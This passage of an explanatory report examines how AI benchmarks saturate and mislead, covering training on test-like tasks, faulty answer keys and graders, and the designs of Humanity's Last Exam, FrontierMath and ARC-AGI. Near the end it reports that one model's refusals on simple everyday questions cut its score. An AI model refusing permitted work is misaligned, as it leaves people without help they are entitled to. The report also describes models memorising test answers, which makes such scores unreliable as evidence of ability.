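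5. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring answers more likely. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes this adjustment as the point where the learning happens.
6. The developer repeats the process, adding harder questions as the model improves.

A benchmark has nearly all the same parts as a training environment. A talk at the 2025 AI Engineer conference described how one package of tasks, software and scoring rules can be used either to test a model or to train it. Closed questions are easy to train on because of the same features that make them easy to mark.

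Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a post reproduced as *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026). He wrote that laboratories build practice tasks close to the benchmarks, and that "training on the test set is a new art form". Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that this probably happens inadvertently, because researchers want good results on release day and choose training that will help. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such practice tasks in a year.

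If this account is right, keeping a test secret protects its particular questions but doesn't prevent practice on questions of the same type. That would help explain why *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* found no meaningful benefit from private test sets.

#### Does practice count as progress?

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three school mathematics questions with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to work out the next question step by step, while the second may be completing a familiar pattern. The practice makes the second model more useful to someone who needs answers to exactly that type of question. It is a problem if they take the model's score as evidence of broader ability.

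New questions of the same type won't reveal this kind of training, because the model has practised for them too. A test has to change something the model would have learned to do routinely. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks, for instance so that filenames must be lowercase. In tests for *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro dropped from 83.8% to 68.0%.

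Part of each score evidently depended on using the original version of the task. The experiment doesn't show whether the models had practised similar tasks or seen these exact ones, and the altered versions may also be harder. Testing a model that had seen neither the similar tasks nor these ones would also help to tell these explanations apart.

On Epoch AI's podcast, Greg Burnham suggested checking whether scores rise together on two very different hidden benchmarks, such as one for office work and one for video games. If they did, that would point to a general improvement. He added that this could still be misleading, because a laboratory might have bought practice tasks that happened to resemble one of the hidden tests.

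### Checking the answer key and the grader

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors. Fourteen experts reviewed 100 questions from each subject and found errors in more than 9% of that sample. The estimate for the full benchmark is lower because the subjects differ in size.

Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57% of the sample. Most of the faults were wrong answers in the key, often to fairly simple questions. In formal logic, the key to one question marked one formula right and another wrong, though they differed only by a pair of unnecessary brackets. An econometrics question referred to an "equation 16" that it didn't include. When the team removed the faulty questions, the largest Llama 3.1 model's score in virology rose from 57% to 93%.

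#### What 93% can mean

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong for 60 of them. A model that answers every question correctly will be marked wrong on those 60, so it will score 94%.

Now suppose another model scores 93%, or 930 points. If it earned them all on sound questions, it answered 930 of 940 correctly, which is 98.9%. But if it had memorised the key, it could have earned 60 points by repeating the key's wrong answers, and would have answered 870 of the 940 sound questions correctly, or 92.6%. A score of 93% can therefore correspond to an error rate of about 1% or about 7% on the sound questions.

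A score above 94% would be suspicious on this test, because the model could reach it only by agreeing with some of the wrong answers. Real answer keys are less clear-cut, since some of MMLU's faulty questions are just vague, and a good model may guess what the author meant. Still, Gema and colleagues found that in law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, which may be a sign that they had memorised the answers.

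#### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Programming benchmarks usually have hidden tests instead of an answer key. In SWE-bench Verified, a model gets a real bug report from an open-source Python project and writes a fix, which must pass every test. To build the set in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers check each of 1,699 candidate tasks and kept 500.

By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

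- In 49 tasks the tests were too narrow. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the bug report never mentioned, so a working fix with a different function name failed.
- In 26 the tests covered more than the description. One task described a single bug, but its tests checked the fixes for three.
- The other 7 had various other faults.

Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time.

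GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning linked the parameter to about the right version of Django, a web framework. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the tasks. All three reproduced details of some of the original fixes, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

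OpenAI withdrew that recommendation less than five months later, in July 2026, when it estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By the lower of the audit's two counts, 27.4% of tasks were broken and only 4.1% had tests that were too lenient, so a correct solution could fail on roughly 23% of tasks. To score 80.3%, the model must have passed some of those as well, by guessing the unstated requirements or remembering them.

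Lenient tests can inflate scores considerably. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stricter tests to half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and these tests rejected about a fifth of the fixes examined. The top five agents lost 14.56 points on average, and the leader dropped to fifth place. A grader can be too strict on some tasks and too lenient on others, and the overall score doesn't show which fault is larger.

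#### Low scores caused by bad questions

Faulty materials can also make a benchmark look much harder than it is. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed six physics benchmarks. In one case, the grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key listed the same quantity as √6P/18. On the three benchmarks that drew on public exercises and exams, the reviewers attributed only 4 of the 152 failures they examined to the model.

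GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the review. Most of the rise came from cutting the set from 202 questions to 116, as the model's correct answers fell from about 96 to about 91. The reviewers had looked only at questions that GPT-5.6 Sol kept failing, so any faults that had helped it remained. The result for CMT-Benchmark, a set on the theory of solids and liquids, is more convincing because the physicists repaired 29 of the 50 questions and dropped only one. The score on that set rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grader.

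An audit should therefore include a random sample of the questions that models get right. Epoch's audit of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath comes up in the next section.

### Choosing questions that current models fail

Test makers often try out draft questions on the best models and keep the ones that the models get wrong. This guarantees a low starting score, but much of the new test may be only slightly too hard for those models, so the next generation can solve many of the questions at once. METR's researchers gave Humanity's Last Exam as an example of this. The best score on it was 13.4% at the start, and Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that it was 44.7% by April 2026.

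Some of the early rise in scores may not be progress. If a model solves a question half the time, and the test maker keeps the question because the model failed it once, the same model still has an even chance of solving it next time. Running the original models again on the finished test shows how large this effect is.

Keeping only the questions a model fails also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Imagine 1,000 draft questions, 50 of which have wrong keys. A model solves 80% of the 950 sound questions and fails the other 190. It is also marked wrong on all 50 questions with wrong keys, because it answers them correctly. If the test maker keeps only the questions marked wrong, 50 of the remaining 240 have wrong keys. The error rate rises from 5% to 21%, and a perfect model would score 79%.

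According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench, recommends a "-200%" rule, under which questions should be so hard that models would still score zero after becoming three times as good. This delays saturation, but the test can't rank models until at least one scores above zero. Keeping an unfiltered sample of the draft questions can help rank them in the meantime, and it also shows how much selection matters. If models improve a lot on the selected questions but little on the sample, selection explains much of the gain, unless models were already scoring close to the maximum on the sample.

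### Does passing a reasoning test show reasoning?

In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published on 52 benchmarks. On 27 of these, at least one company's models had reached 80%. All but two of the other 25 dated from 2024 or 2025. They noticed that scores often drop when a harder benchmark replaces an old one, and they suspect that high scores may owe more to a test's design and to earlier exposure than to mastery of reasoning.

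Deveci and Ataman's data can't establish that models never learned what the older tests measured. A student who does well in school algebra and badly in a university course has still learned algebra. Deveci and Ataman acknowledge that the new tests may just be harder, and published total scores don't separate the effect of difficulty from that of contamination. Their stronger evidence comes from other studies, in which models did poorly on longer or unfamiliar reasoning tasks, but those studies date from 2025 or earlier.

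Burnham takes a more favourable view of GPQA, though he wasn't replying to their paper. He thinks a good score shows that a model can answer questions of that sort. On Epoch AI's podcast, he applied this view to benchmarks generally, except where a developer has trained a model on the test itself. Adamczewski broadly agrees but finds it hard to say which tasks count as similar.

The MaxxBench results give both of them some support. Small changes to familiar tasks cut the two models' scores by 13 and 16 points, so a task must be closer to the familiar ones than a buyer might assume to count as similar. But the models solved more than 60% of the altered tasks, which would be difficult if they were only repeating old solutions.

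The best evidence that models can reason comes from outside these benchmarks. As Ansari and colleagues point out, AI systems have helped settle longstanding mathematical conjectures, which had no published solutions to memorise. But a model that can reason may still have memorised a particular test. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base scored 100% on HumanEval and could recite nearly all of it, so that score is poor evidence of how well it programs.

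## Writing harder questions that have known answers

The most direct replacement for a saturated question set is a harder one. It is just as easy to grade, since a program or a language model can still check each short answer against a key. The two best-known attempts are Humanity's Last Exam, which covers dozens of academic subjects, and FrontierMath, which covers only mathematics. Frontier models did very badly on both at first. Reviewers later found errors in a large share of the questions, and by September 2026 one model could solve nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems.

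### Making Humanity's Last Exam

One question in the exam asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. About 41% of the 2,500 questions are on mathematics. About a quarter of the 2,500 are multiple choice, and the rest need a short answer, such as a number or a name.

Phan and colleagues gathered the questions in five steps:

1. An expert wrote a question with a single short answer and a written solution.
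2. The submission site put the question to several leading models. A short-answer question went forward only if the models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse than random guessing. Experts made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions beat the models.
3. Reviewers with graduate training scored each question and suggested changes. They didn't have to check the whole solution if that would take more than five minutes.
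4. The organisers and a second group of reviewers chose the final questions.
5. After the release in January 2025, the organisers invited the public to report errors and removed faulty questions. They also kept a private set, to detect models that had been tuned to the public one.

The prize was $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Only about one attempt in 28 made it into the exam.

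GPT-4o, one of the models used as a filter, scored 2.7% on the finished exam, and the best early score was 13.4%. By 1 May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 46.4%. That September, the organisers released HLE-Diamond, the refined set of 1,000 questions. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest on it, with 80.2%, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon with 71.3%.

On 1,000 questions, an eight-point lead is about four standard errors, so Fable 5.2 really is ahead. The other two are effectively tied. HLE-Diamond therefore isn't saturated yet, but scores had much less room to rise when it was released than when the original was.

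The original exam is already going out of use. The testing firm Artificial Analysis lists it among "legacy" evaluations in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, a description of its methods, and gives HLE-Diamond a tenth of the weight in its main index. The organisers' first paper presented the exam as the final academic benchmark of its kind, but the version published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), omits the word "final" from that description.

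### Making FrontierMath

FrontierMath's problems are original and mostly unpublished, so a model can't have learned the solutions from a textbook. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to problems for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics.

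A mathematician writes a problem whose answer is a definite object, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. Other mathematicians then check the answer, look for ambiguities and rate the difficulty. They also look for shortcuts, because a model can sometimes guess the answer from a pattern in small cases.

A model taking the test can reason at length and run Python code. It submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and the grader runs the function for up to 30 seconds. A correct answer earns one point, and anything else earns zero. The model can use up to a million tokens (word fragments), but after 660,000 it has to submit an answer.

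This format lets a program grade research-level mathematics, but it excludes problems that ask for a proof. A model can also get credit for a correct answer that it reached by a faulty argument.

When Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024, the leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. Epoch finished the 300 problems of Tiers 1 to 3 in February 2025 and the 50 of Tier 4 that June, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 private problems, or 13%. Across all attempts, AI models had by then solved nine of the 48 at least once.

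The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version of Tier 4 in September 2026, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. The corrected tier has 43 problems, two of them public, so this score means GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems.

#### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see 28 of the original 48 private problems in Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch held back the other 20. Results on the held-back problems ease the concern that this access inflated the scores of OpenAI's models. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five that OpenAI hadn't seen. GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem in the whole tier, so it must have solved nearly all the held-back ones.

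Mathematicians' use of AI also suggests that the improvement is real. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

### How many answers were wrong

The first serious challenge to Humanity's Last Exam came from FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for scientific research. In 2025, it used human reviewers and AI to compare the exam's chemistry and biology answers with published literature. About 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

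The exam's organisers then ran their own checks, in which experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of questions overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health (Phan et al.). Disagreement doesn't prove an error, since the second expert may be wrong. "Misleading" is also a broad category, which probably explains part of the gap between 18% and 29%. Even the lowest figure, 15.4%, is more than twice the 6.5% error rate that reviewers estimated for MMLU.

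#### Repairing the exam

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. The researchers work at Alibaba, some of them on its Qwen models. Outside experts first judged each question, its answer and its written solution. Several models then tried the question eight times, to show where their answers disagreed most with the answer key. Internal experts made the final decision. If a question was faulty but repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections, and the internal experts chose between them or combined them.

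Only 668 questions passed unchanged. The team repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain because the experts disagreed or nobody available had the right knowledge. These counts overstate the exam's flaws as a test, because many repairs changed only the written solution, which doesn't affect a model's score.

One faulty question was about speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model. A small draft model proposes the next token, and the main model accepts it with probability

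min(1, P_target / P_draft),

where the two P's are the probabilities that the main model and the draft model give to that token. The question asked how often the main model would accept if both were the same model. The two probabilities are then equal, so the answer is exactly 1. The key said less than 1, because a graphics chip may run different calculation routines for drafting and for checking, and these can give slightly different numbers. A model that reasoned correctly from the formula lost the point.

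A chemistry question used wrong molecular masses, so its equations had no solution. With the right masses, three copies of a protein and three of a lipid together weigh 101,553 daltons, and the lipid is cardiolipin.

The corrections raised every model's score on the text-only questions:

| Model | Original exam | Corrected exam | Original, repaired questions only | Corrected, repaired questions only |
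|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

For most models, the gain on the whole exam is about 26% of the gain on the repaired questions. This implies that the repairs changed the wording or answer of about a quarter of the text-only questions.

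The order of the models on the full exam stayed the same, except that one tie was broken. On the repaired questions, however, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first. Someone who used the original exam to choose between two models would usually have picked the right one but would have badly underestimated both.

The gains may be slightly overstated. Reviewers used models' answers to help find errors, so they were less likely to notice a wrong answer in the key when models had given the same one. There is no sign that Alibaba favoured its own model, since Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points, less than most of the other models.

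Models' confidence can also help to find bad questions. After the team repaired a set of questions, the gap on that set between GPT-5.2's stated confidence and its accuracy, measured by the exam's official formula, fell from 63 to 28. Some of the confident answers originally marked wrong had been correct. A test maker with little money for auditing could start with the questions where several models confidently give the same answer and it differs from the key.

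#### Epoch's audit

Epoch AI originally gave a random sample of FrontierMath problems a second review and found errors in about 1 in 20. A full audit in 2026 found far more. On 11 May, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that staff thought most of the flags were valid. Human review was finished by 12 June. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

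Scores rose sharply after the corrections, but the models' ranking changed little. With a third of the answer key wrong, even a perfect model would have scored only about 67%.

### Why harder questions have more errors

Only a few dozen people may be able to check a research-level result in algebraic geometry. They are busy, and each may need as long to check the result as the author took to produce it. Reviewers on a tight budget end up judging whether the solution looks plausible instead of verifying it.

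Suppose 20 of 100 draft questions have wrong answers. A reviewer who solves every question independently might catch 16 of them, leaving 4 errors in the remaining 84 questions, or about 5%. A reviewer with five minutes per question might catch only 4, leaving 16 errors in the remaining 96, or about 17%.

Filtering the drafts against current models then raises the share of wrong answers further.

Errors are also harder to notice when scores are low. If a third of a benchmark's answers are wrong and a model scores 5%, its true score on the sound problems is 7.5%, a difference nobody would notice. The errors become obvious only when models can solve most of the sound problems, because faulty ones then make up much of what the models still fail. Better models are also better at finding errors, which may be why Epoch's 2026 review found so many that its human reviewers had missed.

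FrontierMath only partly fits this explanation. Epoch corrected or removed 38% of the problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier, compared with 43% in the easier tiers, perhaps because authors and reviewers took more care over the hardest problems. But Epoch removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 and only 5 of the 128 faulty ones elsewhere. If Epoch removed the ones it couldn't repair, then errors were harder to fix in the hardest problems.

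The audits also differed in thoroughness, so the error rates they found (6.5% for MMLU, 15% to 29% for parts of Humanity's Last Exam and 42% for FrontierMath) aren't directly comparable. A test maker can still plan for errors in at least a tenth of expert-level questions. The best protection is to have a second expert solve a random sample before release without seeing the answer key. If the second expert's answers differ from the key on 10 of 50 questions, the whole set needs checking.

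### Ways to make a question set last longer

#### Replacing the questions

LiveBench, released in June 2024, draws on recent material such as new papers and competitions. The plan was to replace about a sixth of the questions each month. LiveCodeBench, from March 2024, collects problems from programming contests and records their dates, so a tester can limit a test to those published after a model finished training.

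Regularly replacing questions limits contamination, but neither LiveBench nor LiveCodeBench stayed useful for ranking the best models. The top five models on LiveBench were tied at around 79% by late 2025, about 17 months after the benchmark's release. LiveCodeBench was on Artificial Analysis's legacy list by October 2026, at most 31 months after its release.

A test maker can replace easy questions with harder ones instead of adding more of the same difficulty. Artificial Analysis uses only the 40 hardest of the 70 problems in CritPt v2, a physics benchmark. That lowers scores immediately but leaves a very small test, with a standard error of about eight percentage points at a score of 50%.

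#### Generating questions with a program

A program can write new questions from a template and calculate the answers. The GPQA question about two quantum states is a good candidate. The uncertainty in a state's energy is roughly ħ/τ, where τ is its lifetime and ħ is 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolt-seconds. A lifetime of 10⁻⁹ seconds gives an uncertainty of 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, and a lifetime of 10⁻¹⁰ seconds gives ten times as much. A script can choose any two lifetimes, add the uncertainties and produce one energy difference that is clearly large enough to distinguish the states and three that aren't.

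The answers are always correct if the formula is correct. Each extra question takes almost no work to produce, and no one can memorise the answers because there are endless variants. But a developer can use the same kind of script to produce training questions.

There is little evidence that templates delay saturation, since *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* found no significant benefit. Making calculations longer often doesn't help either, because a model that can run Python multiplies 1,000-digit numbers as easily as short ones. Generated questions are most useful for checking whether a model can perform one well-defined skill reliably, since a tester can ask 10,000 of them.

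#### Collecting questions that fool the model

Dynabench, which Facebook's AI researchers launched in 2020, collects test examples in repeated rounds. A person writes an example, sees the model's answer at once and keeps trying until the model gets one wrong. Other people confirm that the example is fair. Researchers then train a better model, partly on those examples, and start another round against it.

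Humanity's Last Exam used the same idea for a single round. Experts wrote a question that the models got wrong about once in every five or six attempts. Later rounds should be harder. Claude Fable 5.2 solves about 80% of HLE-Diamond, so if people wrote similar questions today, it would fail only about a fifth of those that the 2024 models failed. Writing another exam the same way might then take 140 attempts per accepted question, up from 28 for the original.

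One round of Humanity's Last Exam lasted 20 months before its makers replaced it. Evidence on Dynabench's question sets is harder to find, but none of them appears among the current or retired tests that Artificial Analysis lists, which suggests they never became standard for today's frontier models. Collecting questions this way is a good way to find one model's weaknesses but a poor way to measure progress, because each round targets whatever the latest model does badly.

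### What the questions cost

The prizes for Humanity's Last Exam came to $200 per question, but most of the work was unpaid. If each of the 70,000 attempts took 15 minutes and an expert's time is worth $100 an hour, the writing would cost $700 per accepted question, including the prizes. Two five-minute reviews of each of the 13,000 drafts would add almost $90. The total would be about $800 per question, or $2 million for the exam. Over 20 months of use, that is about $100,000 a month.

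A Tier 4 problem must have taken much more work. If one mathematician spends 20 hours writing it, another spends 10 hours solving it, and both are paid $150 an hour, each problem costs $4,500. Fifty of them cost $225,000, or about $16,000 for each of the 14 months until saturation. Both estimates leave out staff, software and later audits, and doubling the assumed hours would nearly double them.

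| Question set | First result | Latest or final result | Months of use | Rough cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.4%, early 2025 | 46.4%, May 2026 | 20, until HLE-Diamond | $800 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14, until saturation | $4,500 |
| LiveBench | June 2024 release | Top five tied near 79%, late 2025 | About 17, until the tie | Varies by source |
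| LiveCodeBench | March 2024 release | On a legacy list by October 2026 | At most 31 | Low, as contests supply the problems |

Tier 4's cost per month looks low, but it had too few problems to measure small improvements. The rise from about 5% to GPT-5 Pro's 13% was only 1.4 standard errors, so it could be luck. A test needs about 700 questions to reliably distinguish a model that scores 80% from one that scores 84%. That many would cost around $560,000 at the exam's price per question and more than $3 million at Tier 4's. A very hard question set is therefore likely to be too small to rank the best models precisely, unless its maker has an unusually large budget.

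### When to write closed questions anyway

A closed question set is now a poor choice for ranking frontier models over several years. The two best-funded attempts lasted 14 and 20 months, and AI has progressed faster since they began. Epoch itself has moved on to unsolved problems with *FrontierMath: Open Problems*.

Closed questions are still the right choice when the job is to answer such questions. A hospital that wants a model to look up drug doses can write 1,000 questions from its own reference books. A pharmacist can check each answer in a minute, so the answer key should be nearly free of errors. Saturation doesn't matter here, because the hospital needs to know whether a model gets at least 99.5% right, not which model is best.

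Questions with known answers can also test what a model knows and whether it admits ignorance. Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 private questions, measures how many answers are right and, separately, how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have said it didn't know. Two models with the same accuracy can differ widely on the second measure, which helps people who rely on their answers see which one guesses more.

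A developer can also use a closed set to check that an update hasn't damaged an existing skill. A drop from 96% to 90% on 1,000 sound questions is a clear warning, even if every leading model scores 96%. For this check, the developer should keep the questions the same for as long as possible and keep them out of the training data.

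## Finding tasks that people find easy and models find hard

By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old open problem about networks. That month it scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games. People who finish a game typically take about eight minutes. OpenAI called the low score puzzling in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

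Harder exam questions would not have exposed that gap. With easy tasks, the test maker also doesn't need to pay experts, because any careful adult can check the answers, and a developer can't blame a failure on missing specialist knowledge. But good easy tasks are difficult to produce in large numbers, and models can soon score well on them. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in under six months, whereas Humanity's Last Exam was in use for 20 months.

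### Why easy tasks run out

If a task is simple enough to explain in a paragraph, a developer can usually produce thousands more like it and train a model on them, as with GPQA's science questions. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) warns that a model can write and solve millions of such tasks itself. Almost any new test task then resembles something in the training data.

The foundation believes this happened to its first two tests, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence is a transcript in which Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. The model had certainly seen ARC material, but the public tasks alone could explain that.

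A test maker can instead search for everyday questions that current models get wrong, but the next models answer most of them correctly. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) chose the questions for *Humanity's First Exam* between May and July 2026, partly by looking for ones that a small panel of models got wrong. GPT-5.5, which was on the panel, scored 84.5% on the finished set, and by November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, also on the panel, scored 60.0%, while Sonnet 5.5 scored 91.7%.

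### ARC-AGI and its three versions

François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, rather than how much it already knows. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and an output. The solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new grid.

Suppose the example inputs show blue outlines on a black background. In the outputs, every closed outline is yellow inside, and outlines with a gap are unchanged. If the new grid has three closed outlines and two with gaps, the solver should fill in the three and leave the others alone. People take about 30 seconds on an average task.

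The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the tasks by trying combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5% by training further on each task's examples before answering. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, then became the first general-purpose models to make big gains.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grids as its predecessor, but solving a task requires combining several rules, which takes people about five minutes. That December, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model, with a score of 37.6% at $2.20 per task. A system that repeatedly refined Gemini 3 Pro's answers scored 54% at $30 per task.

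ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with 135 games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has at most seven kinds of action, but is not told the rules or the goal.

In the game cd82, one action rotates a container and another applies paint. The player has to discover that the container's orientation determines where the paint goes, then turn and dip it until the picture matches a target pattern in the top left corner. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes Claude Opus 4.7's attempt at this game. The model had identified the rotation by its fourth step and the paint by its sixth, but it never combined the two facts, and it scored zero. Eight of the 11 people who tried cd82 finished all six levels.

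To make copying harder, the foundation published only 25 of the games and gave the other 110 largely different mechanics. It also checked that new games weren't disguised versions of old ones. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

#### How ARC-AGI-3 turns moves into a score

For each level, the score depends on the number of actions the model takes, a, and the median number among people who finished that level, h:

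level score = (h / a)²

Scores are capped slightly above the human level. A model that needs twice as many actions as the median person gets 25%, and the tester stops it at five times as many. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the total and the last is worth 5/15.

This makes very low scores hard to interpret. A model that finished only the first level of every game, using five times as many actions as a human, would score 1/15 × 4%, or 0.27%. Frontier models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% at launch, which could mean that they learned almost nothing or that they slowly learned the basics of many games.

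ARC Prize's results up to 20 November 2026 put GPT-6.2 first on all three versions, though it shares first place on ARC-AGI-1:

| Version | Task | Early top score | Latest top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 2019 | Grid puzzles, about 30 seconds each for people | About 20%, 2020 contest | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2, March 2025 | Grid puzzles with several rules, about five minutes each | 24%, 2025 contest | 95.8% |
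| ARC-AGI-3, March 2026 | Games without instructions | 0.5%, at launch | 100% |

The 100% comes from the Provider Adapter, a setup that preserves a model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses it when it gets long. ARC Prize's standard setup carries over only the notes the model writes in its visible reply. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% in the standard setup and Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore saturated with the Provider Adapter but still separates the best models in the standard setup. In early 2027, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4, which will focus on inventing new ideas.

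### Trick questions and Humanity's First Exam

Other test makers have used everyday questions with a catch. On SimpleBench, a text benchmark from 2024, people without special training did better than the frontier models of the time, according to its subtitle. A common trick is to change a familiar riddle. For example, a farmer who wants to take one goat across a river in a boat that holds them both needs only one crossing, but a model may give the seven-crossing solution to the original puzzle, which also includes a wolf and a cabbage.

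Humanity's First Exam includes such questions among many other kinds. One asks how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, built the set as follows:

1. They collected elementary mistakes that people had posted on social media and sorted them into 23 basic skills.
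2. They wrote 321 new questions. At least one of five models had to fail each question at least once in four tries, and the failure had to look absurd for such a capable model.
3. They wrote four variants of each question, for example with different names or a different picture, and kept variants that also tripped up at least one model. That worked for 315 questions.
4. Four people tried each original question without tools. The team dropped 64 questions that fewer than three of them solved.
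5. An audit removed another 115 questions, with all their variants, for reasons such as ambiguity or wrong answers.
6. The team dropped one variant of each remaining question, which left 136 groups of four, or 544 questions.

The audit rejected 46% of the groups that had passed the human test, so good questions can evidently be hard to write even when people find them easy to answer.

The researchers then ran 18 models six times on every question. All but two came out after the question writing ended. The strictest score is the probability that a model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each of the four questions in a group four times.

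| Model | One try | Four tries at one question, all correct | Sixteen tries across a group, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
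| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the strictest measure. Refusals caused some of Opus 5.5's shortfall. If refusals and other failures to answer had counted as correct, it would have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0%.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, though only 58% of the questions included an image. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the tested models, classified the errors, but Gemini 4 Carbon classified them independently and attributed 72% to visual perception. The altered-riddle mistake and accepting a false premise together accounted for just 8% of the wrong answers. On groups of text-only questions, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% even on the strictest measure, so a test made only of text tricks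 would probably saturate soon.

### One try compared with many

A model that answers correctly 97% of the time has about an 86% chance (0.97⁵) of getting five independent tries in a row right. A business that relies on five such answers in a row would therefore have a faulty result about one time in seven, even though a 3% error rate looks negligible on a leaderboard.

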